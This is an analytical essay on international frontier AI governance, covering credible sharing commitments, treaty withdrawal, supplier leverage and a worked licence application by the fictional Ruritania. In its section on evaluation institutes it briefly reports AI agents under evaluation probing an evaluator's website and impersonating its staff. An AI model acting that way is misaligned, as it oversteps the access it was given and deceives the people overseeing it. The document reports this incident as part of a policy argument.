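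Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Several countries that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade then objected that they would get nothing in return. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to guarantee access to peaceful nuclear technology. This fits the claim that a leader offers more to laggards who could catch up. Dane Swango, a historian they cite, disputes that the treaty was such a bargain, on the grounds that the United States had not committed to helping members and kept helping some countries outside it. Other studies they cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, which casts doubt on the assumption that sharing older knowledge is safe.

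### When research speeds itself up

In the example, both states always have the same chance of a discovery. AI systems that help with AI research would change this, because the state with the best systems would also do the fastest research. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expects AI agents to make up most of the workforce at a frontier developer in 2027. Leicht (2026) adds in *The Moonshot* that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

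Suppose AI assistance raises the leader's chance of a discovery from 0.4 to 0.5 per period, while the laggard's stays at 0.4. This modest advantage is enough to end the bargain, which previously held by a margin of 0.8. At a gap of two, sharing is worth 42.9 to the leader and keeping the discovery is worth 52.0. The leader stops sharing at every other gap as well.

The laggard could ask for less, such as one unit for every two discoveries, but the gap would then grow and the deal would begin to unravel as payments do. The laggard could also ask for the research tools themselves, so that its chance of a discovery rose along with the leader's. A leader would be more reluctant to share those tools than older results, because the tools would help the laggard most if it went back to racing.

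The timing of an agreement matters because an excluded state that could catch up today may be unable to in three years, and the leader knows this when it decides how long to keep negotiating.

### Treaties, statutes and the way out

If an outsider's threat to build is weak, the leading state has to restrict itself. The most obvious way is to ratify a treaty, which in the United States takes the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Baruch made his offer "subject of course to our constitutional processes", so even a willing president could not have guaranteed it.

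Ratification makes it harder for the United States to enter a treaty but does little to keep it in one. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 with two votes against. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, without a vote in Congress, and a court dismissed a challenge by 32 members of the House of Representatives. The United States left a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, in 2020. The administration did not give the 120 days' warning that Congress had required by law before any notice to leave Open Skies, and the Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

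The United States was allowed to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) and Open Skies treaties under their terms. It left the first to build defences against missiles from smaller states, and the other two after accusing Russia of breaking them. NATO allies agreed that Russia had broken the INF Treaty. But if a leading state left an AI agreement lawfully and for good reasons, an excluded state that had given up years of research would still get no compensation.

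In 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for a frontier treaty, although a president might challenge it, as the Justice Department challenged the Open Skies requirement.

The length of the notice matters as much as who gives it. If the leading state can leave on six months' notice, a state that owns chips but needs about a year to build a data centre will be unprotected for at least six months after the exit. Two years' notice, with all deliveries continuing during that time, would let it prepare.

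Domestic law can constrain the US government more than a treaty, because American courts enforce it against American officials. Congress could direct the Commerce Department to license any applicant certified by an agreed body, and let applicants sue if the department refused. A later Congress could repeal the law, but that normally requires both chambers and the president, whereas a new administration can drop its predecessor's export rule on its own. Leicht describes Congress as frozen by AI politics and institutional dysfunction, which would make such a law hard to pass but also hard to repeal.

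Laws can also prevent a government from keeping a promise. While Baruch's plan was before the United Nations, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted the sharing of nuclear information with other countries. The Act cut off even Britain, which had sent its bomb experts to join the American wartime programme. An excluded state should check that the leading state's laws allow it to deliver what it promises, and ask it to change any that don't before they sign an agreement.

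### Giving the decision away

A leading state can also hand the decision to someone else. Baruch's Authority was an ambitious example, because it would have both run the dangerous plants and judged who had broken the rules. The plan he adapted, drawn up in March 1946 by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, dealt more carefully with the risk that the arrangement would collapse.

The Authority's reactors and factories would have stood in many countries, in what the committee called a "strategic balance". If the system broke down, each country could seize the plants on its own soil, so the United States would have given others the means to catch up if it cheated. The plan would still have let the United States keep its head start for a while. According to the copy at the Nuclear Museum, the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start, and left the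 date for stopping to later high-policy decisions.

An AI authority could place its training clusters in the same way. If India hosted a fifth of the approved computing power and the leading states later refused it a licence, India could take over the site, provided it also held the keys to any remote locks on the chips.

Leading states would object that a seized cluster could train something dangerous within weeks. Baruch had the same worry about reactors, and thought a country that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months. An outsider that can seize a cluster to punish a broken promise can also seize one unprovoked. The authority would have to keep enough clusters outside any one host's reach to make seizure unattractive, while leaving the host enough to punish a broken promise.

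### Delivery in stages

Staged delivery reduces what either side can lose at once, but it helps only if both sides give something of similar value in each stage. In the model, each unit of knowledge is exchanged for one more period of restraint. The Baruch Plan also had stages, but the Soviet Union had to provide information in the early ones, while the United States would give up its bombs only in the late ones.

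Suppose the leading state in the invented licence example delivers in ten stages. At each stage it gives up 5 of the 50 it would gain by refusing, and the excluded state provides inspections and help against smuggling worth 8 in return. After any of the first nine stages, the leading state would lose more by stopping than it would save. But nothing follows the tenth. If refusing then would still lose it 20 in reputation, the leading state delivers. If other governments mind less because nine-tenths of the promise has been kept, it might lose only 2, and it refuses. The excluded state can foresee this and hold something back before the ninth stage, so the problem spreads to earlier stages, as it does with payments.

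The model has no known last stage because nobody knows when the breakthrough will come. Negotiators could get a similar effect by having the excluded state keep contributing after it receives its licence. A state that polices chip exports or hosts inspectors indefinitely can withdraw that cooperation if its licence is later restricted.

Leading states could permit training in steps, each allowing more compute. Each step would give them evidence about the applicant's safeguards, which they would not have if they granted full permission at once. The compute limits would have to rise as the frontier advances.

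### Machines and memory

Outsiders have the most leverage when they supply something the leading states cannot replace. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machines needed to print circuits on the most advanced chips. These chips also need fast memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

Leicht proposes to use these supplies as a "coercion shield" for a joint frontier project. If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, its members would withhold machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory. He aims the threat at Nvidia as much as at the government, because the company depends directly on these supplies and has influence in Washington. The demand would be small, since the United States would only have to keep selling chips.

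The same threat could support a promise of licences. Suppose that in the licence example, where the leading state gains 30 by refusing, losing these supplies would leave it 60 worse off. It would then grant the licences if it thought the suppliers were more likely than not to cut it off. But doing so would lose the suppliers their best customer and anger a government that helps to defend them. Leicht himself calls the shield a highly risky bet, which would use up leverage that might otherwise help the members secure access.

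His argument also has an internal tension. He writes that allies can't rely on the present American administration because no interdependence or economic incentive truly binds it, yet the shield works only if Washington compares the consequences and chooses the easier course. Both claims may be true if Nvidia's influence works where diplomacy doesn't, but a plan costing hundreds of billions would then depend on that influence.

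Only a few countries have this kind of leverage. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could use it to get a published way for every excluded state to qualify, or they could accept private exemptions and leave the others excluded. Leicht expects Washington to offer such exemptions. He also doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join a rival project, because they need American security guarantees.

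The suppliers would also have to act early. A machine already installed in Arizona keeps working for years, though it needs parts and servicing, and American factories would have time to look for substitutes. Suppliers could enforce a promise due in 2036 only if they were still indispensable then.

### Buying access or building

Some states may do better without a licence. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers need frontier AI but should buy it, because they lack the capital, energy, chips, talent and revenue to build it. Their most ambitious plans would only match the computing power the United States had a year earlier. He thinks a half-successful national project is especially dangerous because it fails slowly. Ministers keep believing it will solve the problem, and may force their own firms to use worse systems to sustain it.

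He proposes that governments negotiate national framework agreements with foreign developers and prepare for three risks. A supplier may raise prices, which a country can resist by making it easy to switch to another. It may reduce supply when computing power is scarce, so a country should buy from data centres in several places and build some of its own. It may also cut the country off completely, in which case secure domestic data centres for defence work would help, as would a weaker model from a close ally, such as one from France's Mistral.

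In that essay Leicht treated a complete cut-off as an extreme measure that would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time. The June 2026 directive then stopped foreign access to a leading model overnight. In *The Moonshot*, written that month, he estimated that competing would cost about $500 billion over four years, and warned that his figures might be far off.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
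| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power at the start | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

The most likely members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht thinks they might have a frontier model about two years after launch if all went well. He sees little point in a cheaper version that stays a few months behind. A follower can't copy the best American systems if the United States keeps them to itself, and if the United States sells access, buying it costs less than building a copy.

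The members would have their own commitment problem, since Washington could tempt them away one at a time. Leicht would make them hand over most of the money, talent and infrastructure access in advance, in a form they could not take back if they left, and would lock up their shares in the project. Governments asking a leading state to bind itself could point to this as proof that they had bound themselves too. But he would also let other countries pay for guaranteed access without a full vote, which would put them in much the same position towards the project as its members are in towards the United States now.

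He ends by predicting that no one will build it. He expects governments to keep negotiating access and hoping the supply continues, which he considers a decently hedged bet for now.

For most countries he is probably right about buying. Ghana or Peru could not credibly threaten to spend $500 billion, and a diverse set of suppliers would do more for their hospitals and schools than a licence they could not use. The case for buying is weaker for the few countries that could build together, because they fall further behind if they only buy. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, these countries' ability to compete helps make a leader's offer believable, even if they never use it.

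Keeping that ability costs money, however, and the model suggests that a small investment would do little. A leader that feels safe at a gap of three will not share just because its rival has bought a small cluster. A licensing regime could also forbid projects that start late, so states hoping to join have to decide whether to fund one while they are still negotiating, when they know least about whether the leading states will keep their promises.

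## A worked application for a frontier licence

A state can test a treaty's entry rules before signing by working through an application on paper. The applicant here is Ruritania, a fictional country that lawyers traditionally use in examples. The treaty clause is also invented, and its deadlines and numbers are only illustrations. Ruritania has 30 million people, an AI regulator, an institute that tests models, and one company with 20,000 H100s. Running at half speed, those chips would need about 16 weeks for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its navy also runs a computing centre that foreigners may not enter.

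Ruritania is applying for jurisdictional certification. If it passes, its own regulator may license frontier training by companies on its territory.

### What an inspector could check

Ruritania's tests use "shall" so that a failure can be proved. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment explains that its agreements with companies must by law be verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The committee's lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should", which appear in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, because nobody can prove that a signatory has broken a commitment worded that way.

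To pass the first test, the applicant's regulator must be able to stop any training run within 24 hours. A lawyer can check that the statute gives the regulator this power without a minister's consent. An inspector can time a drill in which the regulator orders an unannounced halt and the chips go idle. No international body does this today. A drill can't show whether the regulator would give the same order when the country's only AI company was a week from finishing its best model. The panel would have to judge that from the regulator's budget, appointments and past decisions.

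The United States might fail this test. Its government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, asked OpenAI in June 2026 to withhold GPT-5.6, but both models were already finished. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that no American authority has the legal power to halt dangerous development before that point. An applicant could fairly ask the leading states to take the same test.

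The security of model weights is harder to measure. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND set out the five-level scale that Belfield uses. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal insiders, and level 5 is for a laboratory that a major state has made a priority target. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Private firms can stage many of the attacks that level 3 should withstand. Only a few intelligence agencies could stage a realistic attack on level 5, and the best of them belong to states with an interest in the result of the test. A failed attack would also prove little, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

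A treaty that required level 5 would probably shut out everyone. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts frontier companies at about level 3. It describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, estimates that most frontier companies are between levels 2 and 3. Ruritania's clause requires the level that the leading states' own laboratories have to meet. This is fair, but the level may be too low to be safe, in which case it should be raised for everyone.

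Inspecting declared data centres comes closest to an objective test. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because even developers struggle to verify many properties of their models. Ruritania would file a list of its chips, servers, memory and cooling equipment, and inspectors would count the equipment. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, likens such a list to the inventories of nuclear material that states send the IAEA. She rates it hardly feasible for now, because no central body exists to demand or receive it.

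Outsiders can already do part of the work. Epoch AI, which has no inspection rights, estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. But counting declared chips can't prove that there are no others. Someone has to decide how much doubt is tolerable, as governments did in 1963 when they negotiated over how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed. According to War on the Rocks, the numbers each side proposed came from political judgement, not from seismologists.

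Examiners could test how well Ruritania's institute evaluates models by giving it one whose dangerous abilities they already know and counting how many the institute finds. Experienced evaluators could run this test now, though they would have to choose which dangers to include and change the test often. The institute must also keep the models it tests contained. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, AI agents being evaluated by another organisation probed its website and impersonated its staff. A small state could share a laboratory with its neighbours, as Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest in an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

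The last test is incident reporting. Inspectors can check that the law requires companies to report serious incidents within, say, 72 hours, and can compare the reports with what journalists and researchers found independently. Krawec thinks a public database of such open sources is feasible almost immediately, because it needs no government's consent. Interpreting the number of reports takes judgement, because a country with none may be careful or may be failing to report incidents, and a rule that penalised countries for reporting would discourage them from doing so.

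### Why a fixed compute threshold ages

The treaty also has to define which training needs a licence. A fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP would become less reliable over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites efficiency gains of two- to sixfold a year and reports that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

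If efficiency triples every year, training a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP model will take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years. If efficiency instead grows sixfold every year, it will take about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. About 740 H100s running at full speed could do that in a week, while the original run would need 160,000 to finish in the same time. Over the same three years, a leader that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and increases its training compute fivefold every year will reach 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 125 times its starting point.

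It is very uncertain how fast better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and tests on a single capability scale and compares models by their training compute. Its central estimate is a sixfold reduction a year, with a range from one to fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute that any later model needed to match an earlier one. At that rate, sixteen H100s could in three years' time train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in under eight hours.

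Evidence also suggests that small developers gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its measured and extrapolated gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose value depends on the scale of training. If so, a country limited to small training runs would not get the full yearly improvement, and the threshold would become outdated more slowly for that country.

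Drafters could instead index the threshold, for example at a tenth of the largest training run so far, or define it by what a model can do. The table shows where each kind of threshold would be after three years, expressed as the strongest model a state could train without a licence. Model strength is measured in effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

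| Line | Position after three years (FLOP) | Strongest unlicensed model, in today's terms (FLOP) | Leader's largest run compared with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ to 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 125 times |
| A tenth of the largest run | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 3.4 × 10²⁸ to 2.7 × 10²⁹ | 10 times |
| The capability of today's 10²⁶ FLOP model | 3.7 × 10²⁴ down to 4.6 × 10²³ | 10²⁶ | 3,375 to 27,000 times |

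*The ranges assume efficiency gains of three and six times a year.*

The capability line is the safest because it holds the danger steady, but it is the worst for an excluded state because it leaves everyone without a licence thousands of times behind the leaders. The indexed line keeps them within a factor of ten and lets them train models far stronger than any that exist now. It also relies on the leaders to disclose their largest training runs honestly.

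An indexed line would be easier to administer than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted two public models above 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. They expected the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run to stay at about 14 to 16 a year. An agency with a fixed line would soon need many more inspectors or have to inspect less carefully.

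Capability lines also have practical problems. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, and most benchmarks become too easy within months or a few years, as Ho and colleagues note. Even so, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in the policies of twelve companies, including G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposes early-warning thresholds that a model would reach before it became dangerous.

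A training-compute threshold also misses what happens after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold counts training compute, and none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model, although running a model for longer can make it more capable. The paper still treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen, which seems right. Ruritania's clause uses an indexed compute threshold to decide who must apply, and capability tests during each run to decide whether the run may continue.

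### The clause

1. Any party may apply by filing evidence on the five tests in the annex. The tests in force on the filing date shall apply until the final decision.
2. Within 30 days the secretariat shall list everything that is missing. It may not ask for more later.
3. The secretariat shall draw five panel members by lot from a list of 60 people that the parties agreed when they signed. No member may be a citizen of the applicant or of a leading state. People stay on the list until the parties agree on their successors.
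4. Within 180 days of the secretariat's notice, the panel shall decide by majority and publish its reasons on each test. The clock stops while the applicant obstructs an inspection.
5. If the panel misses the deadline, the applicant receives the licence.
6. The applicant or any other party may appeal within 30 days. Seven other people from the list shall rule within a further 90 days, and their ruling is final.
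7. A panel shall review each licence every two years and the annex every year.
8. The licence requirement expires ten years after the treaty takes effect, unless two-thirds of all parties, including half the excluded states, renew it for up to five years.

The annex holds the numbers so that the parties can revise them without amending the treaty. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls its own numerical limits guesses and suggests that the final text might leave such details out. But easy revision also lets the parties tighten the requirements for an excluded state. Some security measures, such as new facilities and special hardware, take years to build, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets those out first for that reason. Paragraph 1 freezes the tests at filing, so an applicant that built what the annex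 required can't fail because the annex changed later. It doesn't protect a state that is still building, so changes to the annex should come with several years' notice.

Suppose Ruritania files on 1 March. By 31 March the secretariat has asked for the missing purchase records of two chip shipments. Inspectors run the stopping drill, which takes nine hours, and the institute finds most of the dangers in its trial model. By the 27 September deadline, the panel votes three to two to refuse, because inspectors have not seen inside the naval computing centre. The panel must give this reason in writing, so Ruritania knows what to fix. On appeal, Ruritania lets inspectors meter the centre's electricity use and compare it with the declared number of chips. The appeal members grant the licence on 25 January.

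The case has taken 330 days. At the recent rate, the leaders' largest training run has grown more than fourfold in that time. A shorter procedure would leave less time to catch a lie. Even so, Ruritania has its final ruling in less than half the time China waited for an interim report at the World Trade Organization.

No government votes on Ruritania's application, so no neighbour can demand that it change its name, as Greece did with North Macedonia. Nor can one government empty the panel by blocking appointments, because the people already on the list stay on it. But governments will fight over who gets on the list. A leading state that can influence 12 of the 60 eligible people has about a 5% chance of getting a majority in a draw of five, and one that can influence 24 has about a 31% chance. The excluded states should therefore bargain as hard over who is listed as over the tests.

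### A dishonest applicant

Suppose Ruritania has hidden a second cluster in a mine, where inspectors may not find it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and how an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's undeclared nuclear work in 2002. Informants helped both under the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors, and in Iran, which was subject to IAEA safeguards. The panel should therefore accept evidence from anyone, including the applicant's own engineers, and treaty members should offer asylum to those who provide it.

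Lying about a cluster should void the licence and bar a new application for, say, five years. This will not deter every government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Larger training runs are harder to hide. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* points out that a run well beyond the current frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months. But matching today's frontier takes fewer chips each year. If 740 are enough three years from now, a state could hide them in a mine.

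Either side could also abuse paragraph 5. An applicant could delay inspectors until the deadline passed and then collect its licence, so the clock stops when it obstructs them. A leading state might allege obstruction to stop the clock indefinitely, so the panel must decide each allegation within a week and publish its decision.

### Evidence nobody can show

A leading state may tell the panel that its spies have seen Ruritanian officials promise model weights to a hostile government, but refuse to give details because they would identify the source. If the panel accepts such claims, a leading state can block any applicant by making one, but if the panel ignores them, it may license a state that really is passing on weights.

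The leading state could turn some of its secrets into inspection requests. If it knows of a hidden cluster, it can name the building and let inspectors find the chips, without saying how it knew. Other secrets, such as a private promise, leave nothing to inspect, so the clause could let the panel hear evidence of them in closed session. A security-cleared lawyer would challenge that evidence on Ruritania's behalf, as happens in some national-security cases in British courts. A refusal based on closed evidence should lapse after a year unless open evidence supports it, and the panel should give no weight to evidence it can't see.

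Applicants also have secrets to protect. Krawec notes that the IAEA keeps states' declarations confidential, and argues that developers would declare more hardware on similar terms. Leading states have refused scrutiny for reasons weaker than military secrecy. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for biological weapons because it feared exposing proprietary information. If Ruritania had kept inspectors out of the naval centre entirely, the panel could have assumed that all the centre's chips were available for training and asked for safeguards on that basis.

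### A sudden rise in danger

If, six months after Ruritania got its licence, researchers published a method that made much smaller models dangerous, a review every two years would be too slow. The clause needs an emergency power that lets the panel suspend all training above a stated level for 60 days. To renew the order, the panel would have to publish its reasons. The power should apply equally in Ruritania, the United States and China. A leading state would then have little reason to invent an emergency to stop a newcomer, because its own laboratories would have to stop too.

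False alarms will happen. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their scale could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when there was none. They regard the method as a prompt for further investigation. A 60-day stop is expensive enough that the panel should want other evidence as well, such as a model crossing an early-warning threshold. Some of the dangerous training may finish before that evidence arrives.

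### A licence without chips

Ruritania's company wins its licence and orders 100,000 new chips. The exporting government refuses to allow the export, citing the naval centre. The treaty could bar parties from refusing an export for a reason the panel has already rejected, and let Ruritania challenge a refusal before the same appeal members. The exporter would then need a new reason for each refusal, and each reason would become public.

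Even if no one refuses to sell Ruritania chips, other buyers could lawfully get them first. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and it may have booked the chips Ruritania wants. A guarantee of computing time would be more useful than permission to buy chips. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost a little over $100 million, less than 0.3% of what Anthropic spends in a year at that rate. The licence could oblige the leading states to have their cloud companies rent Ruritania a tenth of the compute in the latest frontier run each year, at the price their own laboratories pay. The leading states could still break this obligation, and Ruritania's training data would be held in those companies' data centres. But Ruritania would know within months whether it was getting the computing time it had been promised.

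### If nobody decides in time

Paragraphs 5 and 8 favour the applicant when others fail to act. Critics will call this reckless, and for full frontier permission they are right. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes the development of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a model, but can then run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models fit in about one terabyte, so anyone with access can copy them, and other states could not verify that every copy had been deleted. The opinion article in Common Dreams makes the related argument that insurance and compensation work only for harms that someone can pay for afterwards, so the remaining safeguard against other harms is a decision beforehand.

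A wrongful refusal is easier to correct than a wrongful licence, though the applicant cannot recover the lost years. Suppose a year's unjustified delay does Ruritania 1 unit of harm, and licensing an unsafe applicant does the world 1,000. Automatic approval after a missed deadline is then worthwhile only if the chance that the applicant is unsafe is below about one in a thousand. A panel that misses its deadline probably has a difficult case, so the chance will often be higher.

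Automatic refusal has the opposite fault, because a leading state could keep Ruritania out just by delaying the panel. The treaty could set one of several other defaults.

| When the deadline passes | Risk if the applicant is unsafe | What a leading state gains by stalling |
|---|---|---|
| The application fails | None from this applicant | It keeps the newcomer out |
| The applicant gets a full licence | A dangerous model that nobody can recall | Nothing |
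| A new panel has 60 days to decide | None until it decides | Two months |
| The applicant may train up to the capability of published models | Little beyond what anyone can already download | It keeps the newcomer off the frontier |
| The applicant may train at an international site that keeps the weights | Theft from the site, or misuse through it | Little, if the site already exists |
| Nobody may start a larger run until the panel decides | None from new frontier runs | Nothing, unless it wants its rivals to stop |

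The fourth option gives Ruritania something immediately and adds little danger, as long as evaluators test each model during training and stop the training at the agreed level. The fifth could use the "scientific preserves" in the Mint article, internationally governed places where training could continue during a general pause. Ruritania's engineers would gain experience there, but the country would depend on whoever hosted the site.

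The last option reverses the usual incentive, since delay would hold back the leaders as much as the applicant. But it also lets a state that is slightly behind benefit from a freeze, so Beijing or Washington might stall a case to stop the other. A workable paragraph 5 could give Ruritania permission up to the level of published models on the day the deadline passes and send the case to a new panel. If that panel also failed to decide within 60 days, nobody could start a larger run for the next 90. The 90-day limit would keep one failed procedure from halting AI research for years and make a freeze less useful against a rival.

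Paragraph 8 needs a similar change. If the parties failed to renew the requirement after ten years, anyone could train any model without a test. At a threefold improvement each year, efficiency would be about 59,000 times higher by then, and three H100s could do the work of today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in a week. Keeping a promise of equal treatment should not require lifting all controls on that date because a vote failed.

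The leading states' exemption should expire. On the agreement's tenth anniversary, unless the parties had voted to renew the original terms, American and Chinese licences would lapse and both countries would have to apply under the same five tests as Ruritania. They could file two years early and keep running their existing models while the panel decided. The safety rules would stay in force throughout, but the leading states would lose the special position that the excluded states had objected to. A leading state that expected to pass would lose little by agreeing to this, so excluded states should ask for it before they sign and examine the reasons for any refusal.
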